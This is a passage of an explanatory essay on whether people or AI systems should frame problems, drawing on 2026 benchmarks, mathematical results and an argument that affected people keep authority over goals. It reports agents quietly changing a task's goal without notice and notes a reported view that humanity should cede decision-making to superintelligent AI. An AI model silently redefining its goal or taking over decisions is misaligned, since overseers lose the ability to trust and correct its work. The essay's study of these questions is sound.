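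So a language model can write a helpful restatement and still be poor at judging when a problem needs one. A person might be able to make that judgement. In this study it came from a table, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether people would have chosen better.

### Riddles and changes of course

To solve a riddle, a model has to find a new representation itself instead of getting one from a rewritten problem. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used *nazonazo*, Japanese children's riddles based on wordplay. A classic example asks which *pan* nobody can eat. *Pan* is Japanese for bread, and the answer is a frying pan. People have to stop thinking about bread to find the answer, much as they have to relax a constraint to solve a matchstick puzzle.

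On a set of 120 riddles, 126 people averaged 52.9%. Mizumoto and colleagues tested 38 models released between 2023 and 2025, with one attempt per riddle and no web search. Models built to reason before answering averaged 17.6%, and the others averaged 7.6%. GPT-5, the newest model tested, did far better than the rest, scoring within the 95% confidence interval for the human average.

Each person answered 20 riddles, and the scores clustered at 0 and 20, so the human average describes few of the participants. Some of those with perfect scores may already have known the riddles, which came from a public website. The riddles also depend on the sounds and written characters of Japanese, and models process text in chunks that can obscure both. The gap between people and the older models is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but part of it may have little to do with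 restructuring.

Some models reached the correct answer in their traces but then gave a different one. This happened in 39% of Grok 4's errors, 31% of DeepSeek-R1's, 25% of Claude Opus 4's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview's. In these cases the model had produced a workable reading of the riddle but did not select it.

Traces also contain phrases such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate", which can look like moments of insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces to find out whether changing strategy in this way helps. They trained small versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and tested them on mathematics problems. They also tested the smallest model on cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. As a check, they gave the mathematics problems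 to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

Only 6.31% of the traces contained a change of strategy, and these were usually less accurate. On mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of traces with a change and 32.7% of those without one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 33.8% and 65.8%. On crossword clues, accuracy was higher with a change (20.1%) than without one (9.6%), but the difference was no longer statistically clear once the analysis controlled for the specific clues.

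Changing strategy may not have caused the errors, since a solver has more reason to change when an attempt is going badly. On Ohlsson's account, that is also when people restructure a puzzle. Restructuring can make the solution easy for people to find, but changing strategy seldom did so for these models.

An outside prompt worked better. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the models answer again after adding a sentence that told them to reconsider and think step by step. On mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right ones wrong. On crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. The added sentence contained no information about the problem, so a program could supply it as easily as a person.

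### What the 2026 mathematical results required

Small and older models are a poor guide to what the best systems can now do. In 2026, AI systems began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Mathematicians had already tried the obvious approaches to many of these problems, so the solutions are better evidence about whether AI can find a new representation of a problem.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a result discussed in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with one-unit spacing has about 2*n* such pairs, because each point has four neighbours at that distance and each pair includes two points.

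A finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, most points have 12 others exactly one unit away. Four of these are five steps away along the grid lines. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is also a distance of five steps because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes about 6*n* pairs. Larger grids allow better choices of spacing, but the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

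An AI system found a counterexample to a conjecture that most mathematicians had expected to be true and had tried to prove, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author. The system used ideas from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers and fractions. The essay describes this as a new use of known techniques. An expert in that field who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but no such expert had any particular reason to look.

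A solution can use known techniques and still depend on a new representation. In the mutilated checkerboard puzzle, for example, everyone knows that the board has two colours, but counting the squares of each colour solves the puzzle, while trying to lay dominoes doesn't. Restructuring requires only a representation that allows different moves, and algebraic number theory provided one here. The system also wasn't committed to proving the conjecture, as people were. The result looks like restructuring, even if the process was nothing like a person's sudden insight.

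The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is weaker evidence. The conjecture concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Schneier and his co-author explain that the counterexample was quick to check but hard to find among a great many possibilities. They credit a mixture of learned intuition and extensive search. Such a search might succeed without any change of representation, as Kaplan and Simon's domino-laying program did.

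The August 2026 essay concludes that AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, though its authors guess that this will soon change.

AI systems have also produced results other than counterexamples. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compares AI and human texts about the same 11 problems. It lists three of the AI results as disproofs or counterexamples, six as other resolutions and two as substantial progress. The sample is small, and the list doesn't show how many of the results needed a new representation.

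Some evidence suggests that AI results typically combine fields. Ding used software to score the wording of the texts, and the AI texts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the human papers on connecting different fields. The human papers gave more space to methods, limits and further questions. These scores measure how people and companies present results, which may differ from how the systems reached them, but they fit the unit distance case.

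A machine can also try ideas from many fields cheaply. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the model's solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of computation at the company's usual prices. Aenugu's comparison of costs implied that when search is cheap, there is little reason for a machine to look for a new representation. But if restructuring is a search through possible representations, as Kaplan and Simon argued, cheap computation helps with that search too.

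These results make it hard to maintain that people are generally better than AI at finding a representation for a clearly stated problem. They are weaker evidence about the rest of framing, because people had already decided what they wanted to know. Li and colleagues observe that most research on models' reasoning also uses problems that someone has already formulated, and that formulation is hard to study because it doesn't produce an answer.

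Even in mathematics, working out what a problem is asking can take effort. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who collects them on a website, worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A proof checker can't do this. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao, stresses that a checked proof establishes only the formal statement, which may not capture the problem people meant.

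Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2" when translating it for a proof checker, an AI system can refute the statement immediately, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

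## What people may still contribute to a frame

Somebody has to know which version of Goldbach's conjecture mathematicians meant, and that may have to be a person. People may have better judgement about what is worth pursuing, or they may know things that nobody has told the system. Or they may have authority over the goal, whether or not they choose it well.

The hospital manager might have all of these. She may sense that work on the wards will achieve more than work on the rota, she knows that the ward sister will never agree to earlier rounds, and she answers to the board for whichever wait she decides to shorten. Each needs its own test, because a system could have better judgement than hers without knowing what the ward sister will refuse, or could read every email in the building without being in charge of the hospital.

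### Judgement when the goal is fixed

AI researchers use the term research taste for skill at judging which questions, approaches and experiments are worth pursuing. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared the taste of models and people on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model or person designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill made little difference.

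Jaffe and Sherburn gave the people a fair chance. They recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of their task's subject, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the study compared the models with the best attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 still needed only a little over 40% as much experimental computation to get equally far, making it 2.3 times as efficient. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

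The researchers couldn't use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, and a few hours of reading taught them less than they would learn from years on their own projects. Even so, this result makes it hard to argue that people are reliably better at choosing experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn had decided what would count as success before anyone started. The models and the researchers could choose which facts to look for and what to change, but not the goal, which is the part of the frame that the hospital left open.

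Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, tested a different kind of judgement, also with a fixed goal. They collected records of agents working on software and machine-learning tasks and looked for forks, where two attempts at the same task went in different directions or one agent took a wrong turn and later recovered. They showed models the work up to the fork and asked which direction turned out better. Each of the 502 questions appeared twice, with the options in opposite orders, and a model had to be right both times to get credit, so random guessing would score 25%.

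The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible before the fork, but only 21.0% when the evidence came after further work. More time to reason made almost no difference to the scores of the two models Pan and colleagues tested for this.

That looks like a gap people could fill, since the benefits of choosing a good frame also tend to appear late, but nobody has shown that people would do better on these questions. Two people reviewed 100 of them, and 170 of their 172 clear verdicts agreed with the recorded outcome. However, they already knew how the attempts had ended, so their agreement shows that the answer key is sound, not that they could have predicted the outcomes. The weakness may also be temporary, because when Pan and colleagues trained a model on the reasoning of another model that had been told the better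 direction, the trained model made better choices on tasks it hadn't seen.

Models may also be better at proposing experiments than at choosing between them. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models read recent papers on language processing, propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. A separate program attempted all 415 experiments, and three other models judged the results. They considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The six models' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than taking whichever experiment the model had written down first.

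This suggests that people could contribute by choosing among options, as many already do when an AI system proposes methods. But the judges in this study were models, and no person tried the ranking, so people might have done no better than the agents.

### Judgement when human choices are the standard

If nobody has fixed a goal, researchers need some other way to score a model's choices. Several have used what people chose.

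In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level in their choice of earlier work to cite and 18% in the ideas they proposed.

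The human level comes from scoring the 2026 papers against one another, and it is low. In machine-learning systems, the papers covered 13.56% of one another's ideas, on a scale that gives more weight to rare matches. Claude Haiku 4.5's proposals covered 2.30%, about 17% of the human level, in a version where agents could read one another's work.

The studies measured different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict *TasteVal*. *TasteVal* judged agents by whether their experiments worked, while *IdeaTaste* judged them by whether they proposed what people went on to do. People choose topics partly because of funding, fashion and the equipment they have. They also know about unpublished results and conversations that the agents couldn't access, so some of the agents' shortfall is due to missing knowledge rather than poor judgement. The models differed too. *IdeaTaste* included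 Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are much weaker than Claude Opus 5.5.

Zhong and colleagues checked whether the proposals that nobody pursued were good ideas that people had missed. They asked experts to rate AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper. These ratings make it unlikely that most of the unpursued proposals were overlooked good ideas. However, the 2026 papers came from projects that people had already finished, which gave them an advantage in ratings of expected success.

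The agents' proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem and the reasons for studying it than on the approach and the research plan. We would expect the opposite if people were mainly needed to say what the problem is while machines worked out how to solve it.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked eight models to choose between two next steps for a research project. One step was recommended in the project's own paper, and the other came from a similar paper. One project was an agent that answers questions by searching biomedical papers. The choice was between giving it tools that scientists use, such as a way to follow citations, and letting experts approve or redirect its decisions. The project's own paper had recommended the tools.

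Models chose the authors' direction in both orders on 45.0% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Ten people who tried 23 of the pairs chose it 61.1% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so they would have scored 50% by guessing.

It is possible to put the best model roughly on the same scale. Every model changed its answer with the order on at least 12.5% of the pairs, and on each of those it chose the authors' direction once out of twice. If people had scored the best model on one order at a time, it would therefore have averaged at least

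67.5% + 12.5% ÷ 2 ≈ 73.8%

The same calculation puts the weakest model between 51% and 60%. With so few people and a different selection of pairs, this can't show that the best models are ahead, but it doesn't support a human advantage either.

It is also unclear how well agreement with the authors measures judgment. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was closer in wording to the project description than the alternative was. A program that always picked the closer wording would have scored 80%, more than any model, without judging anything. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choices as correct, and experts often disagree with each other. The AI developer Anthropic built a similar benchmark from safety researchers' preferences between proposals. Although it looked for cases where the researchers agreed, it estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only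 77% of the time.

Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of standard in *EurekaBench*. They gave seven agents 26 unsolved or partly solved scientific problems, such as why ice shelves deform as they do, and asked for a mechanism to explain the observations. The best agents predicted new data almost as well as the mechanisms scientists had found, scoring 47.4% against 48.8%. On the study's 306 questions about the insights a good mechanism should support, the best agent scored 42.4%, while the scientists' mechanisms scored 69.7%.

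The agents had been told that insight would count, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the goal. But the questions came partly from what human scientists had already discovered, which favored the scientists' mechanisms, and each agent had four hours for problems that people had worked on for much longer. The agents also broke basic scientific constraints on 10 to 17 of the problems, which is harder to explain by these conditions. An agent that fits the data with a physically impossible mechanism has left out an important fact, which a scientist reading its work might well notice.

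### An oracle that makes no definitions

Mathematicians have their own version of the idea that people will choose the questions and machines will answer them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) recounts a thought experiment by Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist, about an AI oracle that can settle whether any mathematical statement is true but cannot make definitions. A mathematician developing a new theory would ask it a thousand questions, starting with whether the basic properties hold, and would get the answers at once. People would still have to invent the concepts, but most of the confusion they now face in doing so would disappear.

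People could still change the definitions in a problem frame, which the oracle takes as fixed. Suppose a mathematician defines a prime as a whole number divisible only by 1 and itself, and so counts 1 as a prime. She asks whether every number is a product of primes in just one way. The oracle answers no, because 6 is 2 × 3 but also 1 × 2 × 3. The answer is correct, but she can't learn from it that her definition is at fault, or that leaving out 1 would give her one of the most useful theorems in arithmetic.

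In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes doing this kind of work for one of his own papers. The hard part was sensing that something like the main theorem should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to express. Once he had the definitions, stating and proving the theorem was not difficult.

Tsimerman himself thinks that an oracle without creativity is unlikely. Long proofs usually introduce new concepts, so a system that could prove everything would probably have to be good at inventing definitions. The unit distance result already came from ideas that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. A system could also try out thousands of definitions and keep those that lead to short proofs or surprising connections.

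This wouldn't settle which mathematics people want. A concept that shortens a machine's proof may interest no one, and mathematicians often value a definition because it helps them understand something. But then people would contribute by saying what mathematics is for, which depends more on their authority than on their talent.

### What nobody has told the system

Good judgement doesn't help an agent much if only a person knows the relevant fact. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice that they lack such a fact and ask for it.

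The researchers started with 300 tasks that strong models could usually solve, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. People then removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each task. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no number of seconds given for "quick". Another was about schools in northern California but named schools in the south. Each missing or muddled piece had exactly one right answer, which agents could not find in the files or reasonably guess.

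The agents could question a simulated colleague, a language model that supplied the missing information if a question was about one of the planted gaps and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three tries, first with all the information and then when it had to decide whether to ask for what was missing.

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
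|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |

Models often failed by changing the goal without notice. When GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship in a database, it dropped "mentorship" and searched for any badge. This is a small example of a framing error, and a reviewer who checked only whether the query ran would have missed it.

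Most of the gaps weren't visible at the start. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but about 11% when it had only the written request. A manager who reads an agent's frame before work begins would presumably miss many of the same gaps, since neither the manager nor the agent has yet reached the part of the problem where the missing fact matters.

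An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, which would waste people's time. Elfeki and colleagues therefore score questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two fractions:

- precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked
- recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 and its precision is 4 ÷ 50 = 0.08, so its Ask-F1 is

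2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ (0.08 + 0.8) ≈ 0.145

or 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two fractions would be 44%, which would make this exhausting agent look acceptable. An agent that asked five questions and resolved the same four gaps would score 80%.

The gap between the two conditions is so large partly because Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking questions. Ordinary requests are often vague in ways that don't matter or that a sensible guess would resolve, so the results don't show how often missing knowledge spoils real work. They do show that these models were poor at noticing when missing knowledge would make them fail.

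Later agents are much better. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.67, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 77.33. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33. The scores are unlabeled but appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three tries. Not every new model has improved as much. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 50.33.

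Instructions can also make a difference. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents in May. OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of the tasks with its usual settings, and 53% with a better tool for asking questions and firm instructions to use it. The same changes raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 15%, apparently because it tended to infer answers from the existing code instead of asking.

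Elfeki and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. They gave it 0.3 points for each question about a planted gap and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, they added a reward equal to the fraction of the gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries alone also improved its questions on software tasks, and training on software tasks alone improved its questions on database queries, so it had learned something more general than what to ask about one kind of task.

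This reward also contains a judgement about how much a person's time is worth. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 points plus a quarter of a point at the end, or 0.55 in total. If *p* is the chance that a question is about an undiscovered gap, asking it pays on average when

0.55*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 15%. An agent trained this way has reason to interrupt someone even if it expects to be wrong five times out of six. A hospital might want fewer interruptions than that, or more if lives depended on the answer, and somebody has to choose the numbers.

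Elfeki and colleagues could reward good questions because they had planted the gaps and knew where they were. In most workplaces, nobody has a list of the gaps. The simulated colleague also always knew the answer, whereas the hospital manager might not know which wait she meant until she had thought about it. Some people can't say what they know, like the neonatal nurses who recognised infections before they could explain how.

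Still, an agent that asks good questions changes what people need to do. If it asks the manager whether the ward sister would accept earlier rounds, the manager can answer in a few seconds, without reading the frame and spotting the assumption herself. The agent needs her knowledge, but that need is no longer much of a reason for her to review the frame.

### How a business aim became a prediction target

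People can have knowledge and authority and still settle a goal almost by accident. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas spent six months with a company's data science team and described one of its projects in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). The company sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car, and it wanted to improve the quality of these leads.

A program can't predict "quality" until somebody defines it. The team considered predicting whether a dealer would be able to arrange finance for a given person, but it lacked suitable data on dealers' decisions and ended up predicting whether a person's credit score was above or below a cut-off. Each change made sense as a response to the data, the cost or the clients' demands, but the team rarely discussed whether one target would be fairer than another.

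The same person could rate quite differently under different targets. Someone with a low credit score but a steady job might easily get finance from a dealer, yet would count as a poor lead under the final target. The car buyers had no say in the choice of target, and probably never knew that anyone had made one.

The case weakens any argument that a frame is safe because people made it. It also shows that people tend to lose authority over a frame during the steps that turn a broad aim into something measurable. An agent could now take all these steps in an afternoon, guided by the same gaps in the data, and people would have even fewer chances to object.

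### Why authority doesn't depend on skill

Suppose a system were better than anyone at the hospital at choosing which wait to shorten. It predicts the effects of each option more accurately, and people who have seen its past choices usually agree they were wise. There is still a case for leaving the choice of goal to the people affected or their representatives.

The argument begins with the fact that choosing a goal often means choosing who benefits, such as stroke patients or people on trolleys. It doesn't apply to goals that everyone affected would accept, such as removing errors from a rota.

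It also assumes that evidence alone can't settle the choice, just as it couldn't settle which of the hospital's two waits matters more. Someone who believes in objective moral truths might reply that a sufficiently capable system could discover the answer. Perhaps it could, but the patients would have to take that answer on trust, because they would have no agreed way to check it.

When evidence leaves a choice open, the people who will live with the result have the best claim to make it, either directly or through someone who answers to them. This is a moral principle, so no experiment can test it, but much of ordinary life depends on it. A surgeon may know better than her patient how he will feel a year after an operation, but she still needs his consent. Someone who judges decisions purely by their results will accept the principle only as long as it leads to good results, and could prefer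 the AI system's choice without contradiction.

For everyone else, superior skill doesn't cancel the claim. If it did, patients would lose the right to refuse treatment whenever their doctor was well informed, and an accountant with better taste than a client could decide how to spend the client's savings. Skill is a reason to listen to someone's advice and perhaps to appoint them.

Finally, the system won't spend the night on a trolley, as a patient might, and it doesn't represent the patients, who can't vote it out or take it to court. Of the points in this argument, this is the one people could most easily change, because they could appoint a system to decide for them. They would still be exercising their authority as long as they understood what they had handed over and could take it back.

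If these steps hold, the people affected or their representatives should decide the goal, even where a system would choose more skilfully. The system can still suggest goals, predict their effects and point out conflicts between them. The argument doesn't require anyone to approve the details of the rota, but it also doesn't give authority to whoever happens to be using the system. A junior analyst has no better claim than the system to decide which patients should wait, and a manager has a better claim only because the hospital has given her that responsibility and can hold her to account.

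People often object that stated goals are too confused to deserve this respect. The hospital asked for shorter waits without knowing which wait it meant, and the team that Passi and Barocas studied changed its target whenever the data made the old one impractical. If the manager doesn't know what she wants, a system has no clear goal of hers to follow, and it might serve her better by working out what she would want if she thought clearly.

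Often, though, she is confused only because she lacks information. The system can show her how the new rota would affect each wait and ask whether that is what she had in mind. She can then decide for herself whether to change the goal. If the stroke specialist and the ward manager still disagree after seeing the same figures, they aren't confused, and the hospital needs a way to decide between them, such as a board vote.

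This reply is weaker when there is no time to ask, or when those affected can't answer. When a patient is unconscious, doctors turn to the patient's earlier wishes or to relatives, which suggests that authority can be exercised through a substitute without passing to whoever is most skilful. The system also influences the manager through the figures it shows her. An explanation that always put the first wait at the top of the page might decide the question for her before she had considered it.

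### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have begun to argue about this in public. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

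Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

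All of these companies sell AI systems and compete with one another, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what they will do. But Amodei's distinction is worth testing. It is fairly clear with a car, where the passenger names the destination and the car chooses the lanes, but much less clear at the hospital. "Cut waiting in the emergency department" sounds like a task, but an agent that carries it out has to decide which patients come first unless somebody else does. A system could end up governing in small ways in many places without anyone deciding to put it in charge.

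### Which grounds shrink as systems improve

Of the contributions people may still make to a frame, judgement is shrinking fastest. Given a fixed goal, a model has already used experiments more efficiently than specialists, and there is no strong evidence that people are better than models at choices whose benefits come late, where models do worst. People may keep some advantage in recognising which explanations other people will find illuminating, because those explanations have to satisfy people.

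The gaps in what agents know are shrinking more unevenly. Agents have become much better at asking questions, and an organisation that keeps good records leaves them less to ask about. But the facts keep changing. For example, a new ward sister might be happy to start rounds early, and only the people on the ward will know until one of them mentions it. There is less need for a person to inspect the frame for gaps, but agents still need people who can answer their questions.

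People's authority over the goal doesn't depend on skill, so it doesn't shrink as systems become more skilful. But people can lose it in practice if they don't notice that a target is being chosen, as happened to the car buyers. A review that relies on authority would therefore have to check whether the people who will bear a goal's burdens, or anyone who answers to them, have agreed to it, which a test of research taste doesn't check.

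## What is lost and gained when AI frames the problem

People can let an AI system frame a problem without deciding to, which makes it hard to measure how much framing they hand over. For example, a manager who types only "cut waiting in the emergency department" leaves most of the framing to the system.

### How much framing people hand over

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot over two weeks in April and May 2026. A language model labelled each conversation, and the researchers saw only grouped results. According to the labels, the person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked with little or no human input in 18%.

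Most requests were vague, though, typically stating a broad goal, and many asked for the whole result at once. High-stakes conversations ran almost twice as long as trivial ones, but the requests in them were only about a fifth more specific. A person can therefore lead a conversation and still let the AI frame the problem. She might spend ten messages correcting details after the AI's first reply has settled which parts of the problem to treat as fixed.

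Friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, occurred in 49.7% of conversations. In 60.8% of those, a request that left too much out was at least part of the cause.

0.497 × 0.608 ≈ 0.30

A gap in the request caused visible trouble in about three out of ten conversations. This figure excludes gaps that the model filled without the person noticing, which are the ones that could hide a framing error.

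Shao and colleagues didn't measure framing directly, and their data exclude Anthropic's agent products, where people probably hand over more to the AI. They also checked the labels lightly, comparing the model's choices with their own on ten conversations per label. Accuracy was 56% at first, and they revised the instructions until the model labeled the same ten correctly.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking each about nine tasks, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. In 15% of cases people wanted AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none. They generally preferred collaborating with AI to letting it lead. Those open to using AI also described how it should work. In 48% of the usable answers, they wanted it to carry out the task itself. They explicitly kept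 the right to review, approve or override in only 8.8%, though the rest may have taken that right for granted.

The survey can't show whether people want AI to frame problems, because the researchers had already framed the tasks. For example, one task was to adjust a home's lighting, temperature and energy settings for comfort and cost, which already states the goal and the settings that could be changed.

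Many people may still do some framing before they ask an AI. In a survey reported in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a minority of respondents turned to ChatGPT before thinking about a problem themselves, though that minority grew somewhat. Each of the survey's three rounds had between 21 and 35 respondents, so it is weak evidence about other people.

### Anchoring on the first frame

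Designers who have seen an example tend to reproduce its features, even when told not to. This tendency, called design fixation, resembles mental set. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) attributes it to the example's surface features being easier to recall than anything else.

*Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) raises the complication that an AI system often builds its example from the person's incomplete description. The manager who asked for shorter waits may get back a polished plan for new rotas. Because the plan starts from her words, she could easily mistake the system's additions for things she had wanted all along.

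Experiments on how AI affects fixation have had conflicting results, and *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) compares two of them. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) found that people who used an AI image generator became more fixated and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas. Some stopped fixating on the researchers' example and fixated on the AI's images instead. Hou and colleagues (2025) found that generative AI improved people's creative performance in design work, and their video analysis linked the improvement to less fixation.

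Both results could be right. A new suggestion may help someone who is already stuck, while a finished one may keep someone who hasn't started thinking from considering alternatives. *Timing Matters* (2025) partly tests this. People who used a language model from the start of a writing task had ideas closer to the model's than people who first worked alone (average similarity scores of 0.90 compared with 0.65). They also produced fewer supporting ideas (3.9 compared with 5.6), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The variety of ideas didn't differ clearly between the groups.

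These experiments measured ideas, images and text produced in response to a brief. A frame might anchor people more firmly, because its assumptions about what is fixed may never appear on the screen, whereas people can see an image and decide to try something else. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

### When many people get the same frame

A frame can be good for each person who adopts it and still leave them worse off as a group. Suppose ten hospitals share the same problem. Each has a 60% chance of finding a sound frame by itself and a 70% chance if it uses the one an AI system proposes. Each hospital does better with the AI's frame. But if the system gives all ten the same frame, there is a 30% chance that they are all wrong together. If they work independently, the chance is

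0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. The hospitals that got it wrong could then copy one that got it right, provided they compare results and can tell which frame worked.

Research on creative work shows a similar pattern. According to *FocusGen* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that access to a language model improved individuals' work but made their ideas less diverse as a group.

The effect depends on what the model does. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people in Britain for new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. Some worked alone, and others used GPT-4.1 in one of four ways. Four people with experience in a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas. Software measured variety as each idea's distance from the average idea in its group.

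| What the model did | Quality compared with no AI | Change in variety from first idea to final one |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the person's idea | 0.55 standard deviations higher | −0.09 |
| Suggested alternatives and improvements | No clear difference | −0.03 |
| Offered analogies and asked questions | 0.36 standard deviations higher | +0.07 |
| Chatted freely | No clear difference | Not measured |

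Rewriting produced the best individual ideas and the biggest loss of variety. Maier and colleagues examined 20 conversations from each group and found that 18 of the 20 people whose ideas the model rewrote simply accepted its version. Questions improved quality less but made the ideas more varied. A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, supported the main findings.

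It is less clear how alike the models themselves are. A 2025 paper on the "Artificial Hivemind" reported that 25 models' metaphors for time fell into just two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but the models also used 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics the researchers tested.

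The earlier paper had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would make almost any set of answers look alike. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison: pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs still counted as highly similar. The earlier paper's pairs were highly similar two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Neither team collected people's answers to the same prompts, so the studies can't show whether the models' answers were more alike than people's would have been.

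People also converge without AI, as when all nine train designers kept newspapers separate. *Innovating with Generative AI* reports that when entrants in design contests can see the leading entries, average quality rises and originality falls. AI can give the same suggestion to people who never see each other's work.

Limiting what the AI does can help protect variety. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), groups did best when people came up with the ideas, in their native language where possible, and AI only refined the wording. Asking models to play different people was a poor substitute, because the models' answers were less varied than those of any human group. But a writer who gains more by letting AI supply the idea has little reason to protect the group's variety.

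### Losing the skill to judge a frame

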